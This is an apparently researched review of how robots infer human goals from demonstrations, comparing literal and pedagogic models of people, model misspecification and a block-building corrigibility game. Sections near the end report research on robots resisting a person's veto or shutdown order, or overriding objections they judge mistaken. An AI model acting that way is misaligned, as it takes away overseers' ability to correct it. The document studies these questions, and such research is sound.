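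Expecting to be taught didn't detectably harm the human observers' performance, even when the demonstrator wasn't teaching, which makes it harder to blame R1's result on that expectation alone. People who expect a teacher can presumably still recognise an ordinary walk to the goal, whereas R1 has to interpret every move with the same model of teaching.

Malik and colleagues also paired real people with both kinds of robot, in a small cooking study. Its results tended in the opposite direction from the colour experiment's, though the overall difference was not significant. Participants in the cooking study could respond to what the robot did, while those in the colour experiment had finished their demonstrations before either robot received them.

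## Would a more accurate model of the person repair the pedagogic robot?

Giving R1 a more accurate model of the person did not make its inferences more accurate when Milli and Dragan tested it on the Show group's demonstrations. R1 may have lost its advantage in the colour experiment because real teachers don't behave like H1, so a better model of them was the obvious repair. Milli and Dragan used their action mixture, in which a person makes some moves to teach and others just to reach the goal. It fitted the Show group far better than either pure model.

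The paper's introduction describes the repair as letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person is. The plotted results seem to use the same weight for everyone, so a robot that adapts to each person might still do better. Even so, it is odd that predicting people much more accurately didn't help in working out what they wanted.

### Good predictions, poor inferences

Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen by scoring a model in two ways. Suppose a designer has a set of past demonstrations and knows the true reward function behind each one. The predictive likelihood of a model m is the probability it gives to those demonstrations:

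Π m(d_i | r_i)

The inferential likelihood is the probability that a robot using the model would give to the true reward functions after seeing the demonstrations:

Π [ m(d_i | r_i) · P(r_i) / Σ m(d_i | r′) · P(r′) ]

Π is the product over all the demonstrations, and the sum is over the candidate reward functions. Designers usually fit a model by maximising the first quantity, but the robot's success depends on the second.

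Milli and Dragan use an example with nine observations to prove that the two can disagree. The example has two reward functions, which the robot considers equally likely, and three possible demonstrations, called A, B and C here.

| True reward | Demonstration | Times observed | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | A | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reward 1 | B | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
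| Reward 2 | B | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reward 2 | C | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1's predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033. Model 2's is (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so model 1 predicts the data four times as well.

Only B matters for inference, because under both models A is conclusive evidence for reward 1 and C for reward 2. Under model 1, B is equally likely for both rewards, so the robot assigns the true reward a probability of 1/2 in each of the three cases where it sees B. Its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under model 2, B is twice as likely for reward 2, so the robot assigns reward 2 a probability of 2/3 when it sees B. Reward 2 was the true reward in two of the three cases, so the inferential likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. The robot therefore infers the reward better with model 2, even though model 2's predictions are worse.

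(Milli and Dragan print this last figure as (1/3)(2/3)³, which is about 0.099. That is less than 1/8 and would contradict their claim. The data contain only two cases of B under reward 2, so the exponent should be 2, and the claim holds.)

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, so no model could predict these demonstrations better. It does worse at inferring the reward because the robot's prior gives the two rewards equal probability, while reward 2 was the true one in six of the nine observations. With a prior of 1/3 on reward 1 and 2/3 on reward 2, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128. Model 2 did better under the equal prior because its error happened to cancel the error in that prior.

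The example proves only a limited point, because when the prior and the model of the person are both right, no other model gives a higher log score for inference on average. A designer who could find the true model would not need to worry about the difference between predicting the person's behavior and inferring their reward. But no one has the true model, and a wrong model that predicts behavior better than another can still lead to worse inferences about the reward, even if the prior is right.

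The reason follows from Bayes' rule, which says that

m(d | r) · P(r) = m(r | d) · m(d)

where m(d) is the probability the model gives to the demonstration when the goal is unknown. Since P(r) is the same for every model, a model can raise its predictive score either by making the goal clearer or by describing behaviour better in general. The second kind of improvement doesn't help the robot.

Suppose a literal person walks past the grass and wears a hat on nine walks out of ten, whether or not the grass is allowed. One model has the correct probability for the hat but wrongly classifies her as H1 (with α = 1). Another correctly classifies her as H0 but gives the hat a probability of only one half. The first model predicts her behavior better, with an average log probability of −0.74 per walk against −1.04. But the hat is no evidence about the grass, so a robot using the first model is equivalent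 to R1 and scores −0.514 with her, while a robot using the second scores −0.477, the same as R0.

Something similar may have happened with the coloured tiles. People in the Show group often retraced their steps, which is very unlikely under the literal model. A model that makes retracing more likely will fit their behaviour much better, but it helps the robot only if it also correctly captures what the retracing implies about the colours. Milli and Dragan suggest that this distinction may explain why R1 did no better than R0 with teachers, even though R1's model predicted them better.

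They also mention the direct solution of fitting the model for inferential likelihood. This is difficult because the denominator sums over every candidate reward function. The sum is short with eight candidates, but it becomes hard to compute when the person could want almost anything.

### Inferring the goal and the type together

A robot doesn't have to decide in advance whether the person is teaching. It can treat her type t as another unknown and apply Bayes' rule to both at once:

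P(r, t | d) ∝ P(d | r, t) · P(r) · P(t)

Summing over the types gives the robot's belief about the reward. In the grass example, say the robot considers H0 and H1 (α = 1) equally likely and sees the person on the pavement. If the grass is forbidden, both types would certainly be on the pavement. If it is allowed, H0 would be there with probability 1/2 and H1 with probability 1/4, which averages to 3/8. The robot's belief that the grass is forbidden becomes 1 / (1 + 3/8) = 8/11, or 73%, which is between R0's 67% and R1's 80%.

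The next table gives each robot's regret, measured in log score as before.

| Person actually present | R0 | R1 | Robot that allows for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| H1 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.009 |

A robot that allows for both types of person avoids most of the loss from assuming the wrong one, whichever type it meets. Allowing for both also guards against false certainty. With the decisive teacher as H1, one walk on the pavement makes R1 certain that the grass is forbidden, but a robot that considers H0 and H1 equally likely becomes only 80% sure.

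The robot gets this protection without finding out which type it has met. After the walk on the pavement, its belief that she is H1 has fallen only from 50% to 45%. More walks may not help, because both types will always keep to the pavement if the grass is forbidden. If the grass is allowed, the types differ in how often they cross it, but the robot learns everything it needs to know about the grass from the first crossing.

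Learning her type is more useful when she moves on to another task. Suppose the robot has watched her come to ten lawns that it knew were open to walkers, and she crossed eight. Its belief that she is H1 rises from 50% to 87%. When she keeps to the pavement beside an unfamiliar lawn, the robot can assign a 78% probability to the lawn being forbidden, almost as high as R1 would. This works because the robot knew the reward function for the first ten lawns and could attribute everything she did there to her type.

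When a robot knows neither the person's reward nor whether she is teaching, the same behaviour often has two explanations. Someone who steps back and forth over orange tiles may be showing that orange is safe, or she may just like orange. A robot that considers both explanations will divide its belief between them, and seeing more of the same behaviour may not settle the matter. Ho and colleagues' simulated observer, which tried to infer both unknowns, could only weakly tell the Show group from the Do group.

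The problem gets worse if the robot has no list of types to choose from. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a robot generally cannot infer both a person's reward function and how she acts on it from her behaviour alone. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. For example, a person who always does what is best under one reward function behaves exactly like someone who always does what is worst under its negative. A robot can tell whether a person is teaching or just doing what she likes only if its designer has already ruled out most of the other ways she might act.

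### A learner that allows for two kinds of teacher

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, built a learner of this kind for a search task. The learner looks for a target word by proposing one word at a time and asking whether it is relevant. A "naive" teacher answers according to the relevance of that word alone. A "planning" teacher considers what the learner will ask next and gives the answer that leads it towards the target, so she may say yes to a poor suggestion if that will prompt the learner to propose a better one.

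The naive and planning teachers correspond to H0 and H1, and Peltola and colleagues gave the learner three possible models of them. The first model assumes naive answers, and the second assumes planned answers. The third is a mixture of the two, with the same form as Milli and Dragan's action mixture and a weight w on planning. The mixture learner starts with a uniform prior over w between 0 and 1, and with each answer it updates its beliefs about w and the target together.

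In 100 simulated searches of 30 questions each, a planning teacher with a learner that expected planning did best, followed by a planning teacher with a learner that expected naive answers, then a naive teacher with a learner that expected naive answers. A naive teacher with a learner that expected planning did worst. This order matches Milli and Dragan's theorem, although they didn't consider this task. The mixture learner did about as well with each teacher as the learner designed for that teacher.

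These simulations favoured the mixture because every teacher followed one of its two models. Milli and Dragan tested their mixture on real people, who may have followed neither of its models. But Peltola and colleagues also tested their learner with ten students and researchers, who each helped it find 20 target words as quickly as possible. It collected more reward with them than the learner designed for naive answers, and the difference was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01).

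So modelling people as possible teachers can help with real people. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the learner's uncertainty about each person's type, because no participant used a learner that always expected planning. The task also differs from learning by demonstration in two ways that make teaching easier to use. A misleading answer carries no direct penalty for the teacher, whereas a detour in a demonstration takes time. The learner also got a series of answers from the same person about the same target, so it had more chances to learn how that person was answering than it would from a single demonstration.

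### Learning whom to take literally

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn a partner's type from experience. The models followed written instructions for building structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, as in "stack three blocks". Builders usually assume the missing detail matches whatever they have just built.

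Each of the two speakers gave 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. "Pragmatic Pia" left out a detail only when this assumption would supply it correctly. "Literal Lisa" left out details carelessly, so the assumption was right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After every attempt, the builder saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

In the first experiment, the models also rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. All three, which date from 2025, gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. The gap was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models' ratings for complete instructions did not depend on the speaker. People who had done the same task showed the same pattern with a larger gap.

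The second experiment tested whether the models acted on this difference. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. A builder who asks and then builds correctly scores 5 points, so guessing is better only if the guess is right more than 75% of the time. Building on the usual assumption always earns 10 points with Pia but loses 3.3 on average with Lisa. A builder who had worked out the difference would ask Lisa a question whenever she left something out, but never ask Pia one.

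| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures built correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 had shown the largest difference in confidence but asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail and lost about 59 points by doing so with a speaker it could have trusted. The models detected a difference between the speakers but misidentified it. Their closing comments described Pia as easier to follow but claimed that Lisa left out information more often, when both had left out the same amount.

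People adapted more than the models did, though not completely. The 40 participants who asked at least one question asked questions on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. The comparison with the models isn't fair, because people lost no points for asking and got no answers. Even so, people treated Lisa and Pia differently, which the models mostly failed to do.

The experiment is relevant to robots because inferring something from what Lisa left out is much like inferring something from H0's failure to cross the grass. But it is only indirect evidence about demonstrations, since Lisa is careless with words while H0 isn't trying to communicate at all. The builders also knew which speaker they had and saw the right answer after every attempt. A robot that watches someone walk to work usually gets no such correction, and without it even a good learner might never discover that it had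 misjudged the person.

### Which errors in the model matter?

Robots can be wrong about more than whether a person is teaching, and research on wrong models in general is mixed on whether a more accurate model helps. Hong and colleagues found that it did. In their simulated navigation, demonstrators overestimated their control over where they moved or cared too much about nearby rewards. The robot's error about the reward grew with the size of the bias, and a small mismatch between the model and the demonstrator caused only a small error.

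Hong and colleagues then collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the position of the pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and used the network as the demonstrator. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as they changed its model of the demonstrator in steps from a near-perfect pilot to this network.

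This looks like the opposite of Milli and Dragan's result, but in Lunar Lander each step brought the model closer to the exact process that generated the data, and the last step reached it. Milli and Dragan's action mixture fitted the Show group better than the other models did, but it was still wrong in ways that nobody has identified. Their result is also consistent with Hong and colleagues' theorem, because a better model lowers the upper limit on the robot's error but not necessarily the error itself.

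Skalse and Abate also question how Hong and colleagues measure that error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they point out that the squared distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether a robot can safely use one in place of the other. Doubling every reward may produce a large distance without changing which plans the robot prefers, while reversing the signs of tiny rewards produces a small distance but makes the robot prefer the worst plan to the best. They also object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have.

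In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the robot's model of the person are harmless when the robot has unlimited data. They treat a model as a function that turns a reward function into behaviour. The person follows one such function, g, and the robot assumes another, f. If the person's true reward function is r, the robot observes g(r) and settles on a reward function r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r). The error is harmless if r̂ always ranks plans in the same order as r.

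Provided that the robot would succeed with a correct model, they prove that this happens exactly when

g(r) = f(t(r))

for some change t that never alters the ranking of plans. In other words, the person must behave as the robot's model predicts for a reward function equivalent to her own.

An error about how reliably a Boltzmann-rational person chooses passes this test. With β = 5 and reward function r, she behaves exactly as she would with β = 1 and every reward multiplied by five, and that scaling doesn't change which plans are better. But the robot must be able to consider the larger rewards. In the colour experiment it could choose only from a fixed list of eight reward functions, so a wrong β could still do harm.

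As Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the result for Boltzmann models, the robot is sure to learn which plans are best only if the person takes the optimal actions most often. People who are teaching often don't meet this condition. H1 crosses permitted grass three times out of four, although the pavement is just as good. If R0 assumed β = 1 and could consider any reward function, it would infer that the grass is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the pavement, and conclude that she enjoys walking on grass. The robot in Milli and Dragan's example avoids this mistake because it can choose only between "allowed" and "forbidden".

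A robot can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They simulated such errors in grids containing lava, where the robot learned from a single path. The damage was worst when the person and the robot's model of her each had options that the other lacked, and the best option was one she didn't have. Average regret was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. The average was only 0.23 when the robot's model included all her real options plus extra ones, among them the best option.

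The difference arises because an incomplete list can make her choice look like the worst available. Suppose she takes a long path through lava because her only alternative is worse. If the robot's list contains that path and several better ones, but not the worse alternative, it infers that she wants to walk through as much lava as possible. Freedman, Shah and Dragan therefore suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short.

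They also found cases where a wrong list led to better behaviour than the right one. If the best option is on both lists, swapping the person's list with the robot's turns any harm from a mistake into an equal benefit. In these cases, the average benefit of a list that was too long was only 0.04, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.49. But this is another example of how a less accurate model can produce a better result by luck.

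### Learning the interpretation from data

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid choosing a model of the person at all. They train a neural network on tasks where the reward function is known, and it learns to go straight from behaviour to reward. For each task, the training data contain some examples of behaviour and a separate set of situations labelled with their rewards. The network reads the behaviour, predicts the reward of each labelled situation s, and adjusts itself to reduce the average of

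(predicted reward of s − true reward of s)²

This method trains the network to make good inferences rather than to predict behaviour well, so it avoids the gap between the two that Milli and Dragan describe. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions approach the average reward given everything the behaviour reveals. A robot that maximises this predicted reward does as well as it can with the information in the behaviour.

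In the grass example, suppose the training data contain equal numbers of walks by H0 and H1, and stepping on forbidden grass has a reward of −2. After a walk on the pavement, the ideal network would predict a reward of −2 × 8/11, or about −1.45, for crossing the grass. The robot that allowed for both types made the same prediction, but the network's designer wouldn't need to know that there were two types or write down how either behaves.

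Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms, with demonstrations from programs that were deliberately unhelpful. In one test, the demonstrator gestured towards where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that assumed a competent demonstrator made no progress.

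The method needs a lot of labelled data, especially for harder tasks. The next table shows what share of the distance the robot closed when the demonstrator circled the wrong spot. One task was to reach a point, and the other was to pick up an object and place it there.

| Training tasks | Labelled situations per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 81% | 50% |
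| 1,280 | 100 | 86% | 61% |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 93% | 78% |

When the labelled situations did not include places the robot later visited, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the robot learned to pursue them.

A simulator can produce these labels easily because it already contains the reward function, but people's real goals come without labels. A designer could instead assign goals to people and record what they do, as Ho and colleagues did with the coloured tiles. But her instructions would then largely determine whether the network learned from literal behaviour or from teaching, and what people do at home may match neither.

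The guarantee also requires people to keep behaving as they did in the training data. A network trained only on H0's walks will learn R0's interpretation and keep using it even if the same people later start to teach. This change is quite likely when the person wants the robot to succeed, since she may see what it gets wrong and adjust her demonstrations, or follow the designer's advice on how to teach. Schwarzer and colleagues exclude this kind of repeated interaction from the scope of their method, so the designer would have to notice the change and collect new demonstrations with known rewards.

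## When is the literal assumption the more dangerous one?

A literal robot (R0) can start out so confident of the wrong goal that nothing the person does will change its next action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac base their argument against R0 on this problem in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026). In their example, R0 builds the wrong shape whatever the person does, while a pedagogic robot (R1) builds the right one as long as she teaches the way it expects. Milli and Dragan's ranking also holds in this game, but R1 can earn more than R0 on average even when most of the people it meets are literal.

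### A belief with a ceiling

The person and the robot are building a small Tetris-like shape from four blocks, two of which are already in place. The person adds the third, and the robot sees where she put it before adding the fourth. Each new block can go at the side or on top. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The pair earns 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

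| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

If she wants A, the side is the only right place for her block. If she wants B, the side and the top are equally good, so a literal person who makes no mistakes picks each half the time.

Suppose R0's prior probability for A is b, and she puts her block at the side. The probability of that move was 1 under A and 1/2 under B, so R0's belief in A becomes

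b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

R0 can't learn more than this from one move, however rational the person is, because a perfectly rational person who wants B still chooses the side half the time. The grass example has the same structure, and setting b = 1/2 in the formula gives 2/3, the belief R0 reached there.

R0 then places its own block. If its belief in A is p, placing the block on the side is worth 2p on average and placing it on top is worth 2(1 − p), so R0 chooses the side only when p is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is 0.3, for example, her move raises R0's belief in A to only 0.46, so R0 puts its block on top and completes shape B.

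She can't avoid this by choosing the top instead, because R0 would then be certain that she wants B and would add a block at the side to complete it. When b is below 1/3, R0 builds shape B whatever she does.

The ceiling applies to a single move. The evidence from several ambiguous moves would add up, as with repeated walks on the pavement, and R0 would favour A after four of them, starting from a prior of 0.1. But a robot that has to act after the first move may do something it can't undo.

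### How R1 avoids the wrong shape

H1 chooses her move by considering how R0 will respond. If R0 always made its best choice, she would have no reason to prefer either move when b is below 1/3, because both would lead to shape B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have her imagine an R0 that sometimes makes mistakes, choosing its moves by the Boltzmann formula with reliability β_R.

With b = 0.3 and β_R = 1, this noisy R0 is nearly undecided after she chooses the side and adds a second block there 46% of the time. After she chooses the top, it is confident that she wants B and makes a mistake 12% of the time. If she wants A, the side is now better for her by 1.16 points because R0 may complete A by accident. If she wants B, the top is better by 0.68 points because R0 is less likely to spoil B.

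A perfectly rational H1 therefore always chooses the side for A and the top for B. R1 uses this rule to infer her goal with certainty from her move, so it completes the right shape for any prior between 0 and 1.

R1 puts its own block at the side in both cases. Both shapes need a block there, so the person's block decides which shape they build. A robot with no camera that always chose the side would do just as well in this game. The example therefore shows R1 leaving the decision to the person, but it doesn't show R1 using its more accurate belief.

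The paper's theorem generalises the example to what it calls action-separable games. These meet two conditions:

- For each possible goal, H1's best actions are not among her best actions for any other goal, so every one of them identifies her goal.
- Teaching is free. After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

When both conditions hold, perfectly rational versions of H1 and R1 are an optimal pair for the whole game. Her first action reveals the goal to R1, and from then on they play as well as a fully informed team, so no pair of strategies can do better. Earlier methods solved for both players' strategies together, but here going one level up from R0 is enough. Checking the conditions takes an algorithm about as much computation as solving the game with the goal known.

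Both conditions exclude many tasks. The first requires a different action for each goal, so there can't be more goals than actions. No single action could identify one of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues studied. The jumper tiles in Ho and colleagues' experiment fail the second condition, because people had to risk losing points to show that a jumper was strong. The paper leaves to future work the case in which one action is best for several goals.

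The theorem also covers only R1 paired with H1, the top pair in Milli and Dragan's ranking, so it doesn't apply to R1 paired with a literal person and doesn't contradict the other theorem.

### What each robot earns

The payoffs below are new calculations from the paper's reward matrices and assume that neither kind of person makes mistakes. The last column averages over the goals with b = 0.3.

| Pair | She wants A | She wants B | Average |
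|---|---|---|---|
| H1 with R1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| H1 with R0 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| H0 with R0 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| H0 with R1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |

The order is the one that Milli and Dragan's theorem requires, with a tie in the middle because R0 builds the same shape for everyone. R1, which assumes the person is teaching, earns only 0.1 less than R0 when the person is literal. R0, which assumes the person is literal, earns 0.6 less than R1 when the person is teaching. R1 therefore has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the person is teaching is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 1/7.

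The theorem guarantees R0 the better worst case when payoffs are averaged over everything the person might want. Considering each goal separately, however, R0 has the worse worst case in this game, because everyone who wants A gets 0. R1 averages at least 1 for every combination of person and goal. Its lowest average is with a literal person who wants B, who gets 2 if she happens to choose the top and 0 if she chooses the side.

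These results depend heavily on the prior. For b below 1/3, R0 averages 2(1 − b) with either person, while R1 averages 2 with H1 and 1 + b with H0. The two robots have equal averages when the probability of meeting a teacher is (1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

| Prior for A | R0 with either person | R1 with H1 | R1 with H0 | R1 is better on average if the chance of a teacher is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
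| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

When hardly anyone wants A, R0 rarely makes a mistake by ignoring those who do, while R1 often builds A for literal people who wanted B. When b is above 1/3, R0 also puts its block at the side every time, so the two robots behave identically. The literal assumption is therefore more dangerous only in a middle range, where A is unlikely enough for R0 to rule it out but common enough for this to matter.

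The pedagogic model fit 70% of the people whom Milli and Dragan counted as teachers better than the literal model did. If the same share of people behaved like H1 in the block game, R1 would be the better choice for priors between about 0.13 and 1/3. This is only a rough guide, because those people were doing a different task and the experimenters had asked them to teach.

All of this assumes the prior is right. Suppose the designer sets b to 0.1 but half of the users want A. R0 still builds B for everyone and averages 1.0. R1 averages 1.5 even if no users teach, because its choice doesn't depend on the prior. R0 is the best response to a literal person only if both its prior and its model of her are right, so a designer who doubts the prior has a reason to prefer R1 regardless of how often people teach.

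### The power to redirect a robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call R1 corrigible and R0 incorrigible, but they use the word more narrowly than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped to introduce it. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. The block game has no off switch, and nobody in it tries to change the robot's preferences. R1 is corrigible there because the person's next action can redirect it towards her goal, whatever it believed before. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), an undergraduate thesis containing an earlier version of the argument, describes such a robot as "corrigible by design".

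This criterion differs from accurate inference on average. When a literal person puts her block at the side and b is 0.3, R0's belief of 0.46 in A is exactly right, and acting on it gives the pair its best chance. R0 builds the right shape for 70% of literal people, compared with 65% for R1. But R0 fails only people who want A, and they could have done nothing to prevent it. R1 fails people who want B and choose the side. They could have had B by choosing the top, though that helps them little if they don't know it.

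A similar trade-off arises when a person gives explicit orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If she sometimes gives bad orders, it does better than the obedient robot, but only by disobeying some of them. The proof assumes the robot has the right model of her. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience until models improve.

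R1 also seems less corrigible if the person gets a second chance to intervene. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person stop it. A rational person stops only harmful actions, so the robot has no reason to prevent her from doing so. If she makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh them against its own uncertainty. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

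Suppose the person in the block game could veto the robot's block, and that she gave the wrong answer with probability e. With b = 0.3, after she chooses the side, R0 assigns a 54% probability to a block on top being right. Placing it at once is worth 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 points on average and letting her decide is worth 0.54 − e, so R0 does better by letting her decide when e is below 0.46. R1 assigns probability 1 to her wanting A, so by its own estimate, letting her decide lowers its average score whenever e is above zero.

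The veto would protect the person who wants A from R0. But if a literal person who wanted B objects when R1 is about to add a second block at the side, R1 might treat her objection as a mistake. If R1 allowed for some noise in her first move, it would keep a little doubt and defer to anyone whose error rate was lower than that doubt. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that when people's judgement is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. The certainty that lets R1 build the right shape after one move is therefore a problem if that move was misleading.

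Small changes to a game can reverse conclusions of this kind, and *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives several examples from the off-switch game. If the game lasts for many rounds, a robot that is ordered to shut down has a reason to stay on and propose something else, though letting the person answer "wait" removes that reason. If asking the person takes time, the robot will sometimes act without asking. A commenter on the post argues that human error does less harm than a wrong model of it, because a robot that knows exactly how a person errs can allow for her mistakes. In the block game, H0 makes no mistakes, but R1 misreads her because its model of her is wrong.

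### How rational does she have to be?

The theorem applies in the limit where the person is perfectly rational and acts on any difference in value, however small. Real people don't, so the size of the difference matters. When she wants B, the top is better than the side only because of the mistakes she imagines R0 making, and this advantage shrinks as the prior for A falls.

The next table uses β_R = 1, as do the paper's main graphs. The last column, another new calculation, gives the reliability β that the person needs before R1, which is given her β, will build A when she puts her block at the side.

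| Prior for A | Advantage of the top if she wants B | β needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 points | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 points | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 points | about 270 |

Even a fairly careless teacher is good enough when the prior is 0.3, but with a prior of 0.01 she would have to choose correctly 94% of the time between two options that differed by a hundredth of a point. If her β is below the value in the table, R1 makes the same mistake as R0 and builds B.

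The requirement also depends on the robot she imagines. If she thinks R0 is very reliable, she expects it to make few mistakes and has little reason to prefer either move. With b = 0.1 and β_R = 10, she gains about six millionths of a point by choosing the right signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive this effect and show that for priors below 1/3, her β has to grow exponentially with β_R.

She could learn the signals much more easily if someone told her R1's rule in one sentence, or if she watched R1 for a few rounds. Once she knows that R1 always puts its block at the side, choosing correctly is worth 2 points to her whichever shape she wants, and she doesn't have to imagine R0. A person therefore needs extreme rationality mainly when she has to work out the signals from nothing on her first attempt. A household robot will meet people in that position, but they needn't stay in it for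 long.

Experiments on signalling suggest that people manage the easy cases without help. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2025) had 21 students direct a partner to one of five items by naming a single feature, such as "circle". The partner was a program, but the students believed it was intelligent and wanted to help. In the simpler trials, a barrier could make one of the two circles harder for the partner to reach, so that "circle" clearly meant the other one. The students chose the best word 91% of the time when the barrier was there and 77% when it was elsewhere. In harder trials, the barrier only narrowed the best word's likely meanings from three items to two, and had no significant effect on the students' choices (65% against 63%).

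Yun and colleagues also simulated a speaker from the Rational Speech Act framework, whose equations closely resemble those for H1. In the simpler trials with the barrier in the helpful place, this speaker never chose the word that people chose 91% of the time. People were better at signalling than the model and reasoned in a way it didn't capture. A robot that relied on such a model would have misinterpreted people because the model was wrong, even though they were trying to help.

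Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have not shown that people would use the signals R1 assumes. They validated the algorithm by computing the robots' beliefs in the block game for different priors and levels of reliability, without human participants. This confirms that the algorithm does what the theorem predicts when the person fits the model. Milli and Dragan's simulations confirmed the same about their own R1, but it then lost its advantage with real people.

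### Other ways past the ceiling

A designer who accepts that R0 can dangerously fail to respond to evidence can keep the literal model and remove the prior instead of switching to R1. The ceiling comes from combining a literal model with a strong prior. Under the literal model, a block at the side is twice as likely if the demonstrator wants A as if she wants B. A literal robot that ignored the prior and chose the goal with the highest likelihood would therefore complete A after that move and B after a block on top.

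In this game, such a robot does what R1 does and earns the same payoffs, including the slightly lower 1.3 with a literal person at b = 0.3. Milli and colleagues recommend this kind of estimate for a related reason. They prove that if any robot that infers a person's preferences and acts on its estimate would obey her first order, a robot using this estimate would too. They also find that misjudging her reliability doesn't change what the robot does.

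Another proposal is for a robot to learn less from behaviour that it can't explain. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reports that this significantly reduced unintended learning when a person's corrections had nothing to do with the goals the robot was considering, and preserved its performance when the corrections were relevant to those goals. This could help R1 with people who behave strangely, but not with the literal person who wants B and chooses the side, because R1 has an explanation that fits her move well but is wrong.

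The robot can also change the situation so that the person's ordinary behaviour reveals her goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) addresses the same problem, that many goals begin with the same actions. Its robot simulates what it and the person might do next, and chooses actions that gain information about her goal without giving up too much progress on the task.

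A simple version of this solution works in the block game if the rules let the robot go first. The robot puts its block at the side, where both shapes need one. The person then has only one correct move for each shape, so even a literal person gets the shape she wants, and the pair earns 2 points every time. This solution requires a first move that suits every goal, and many tasks don't have one.
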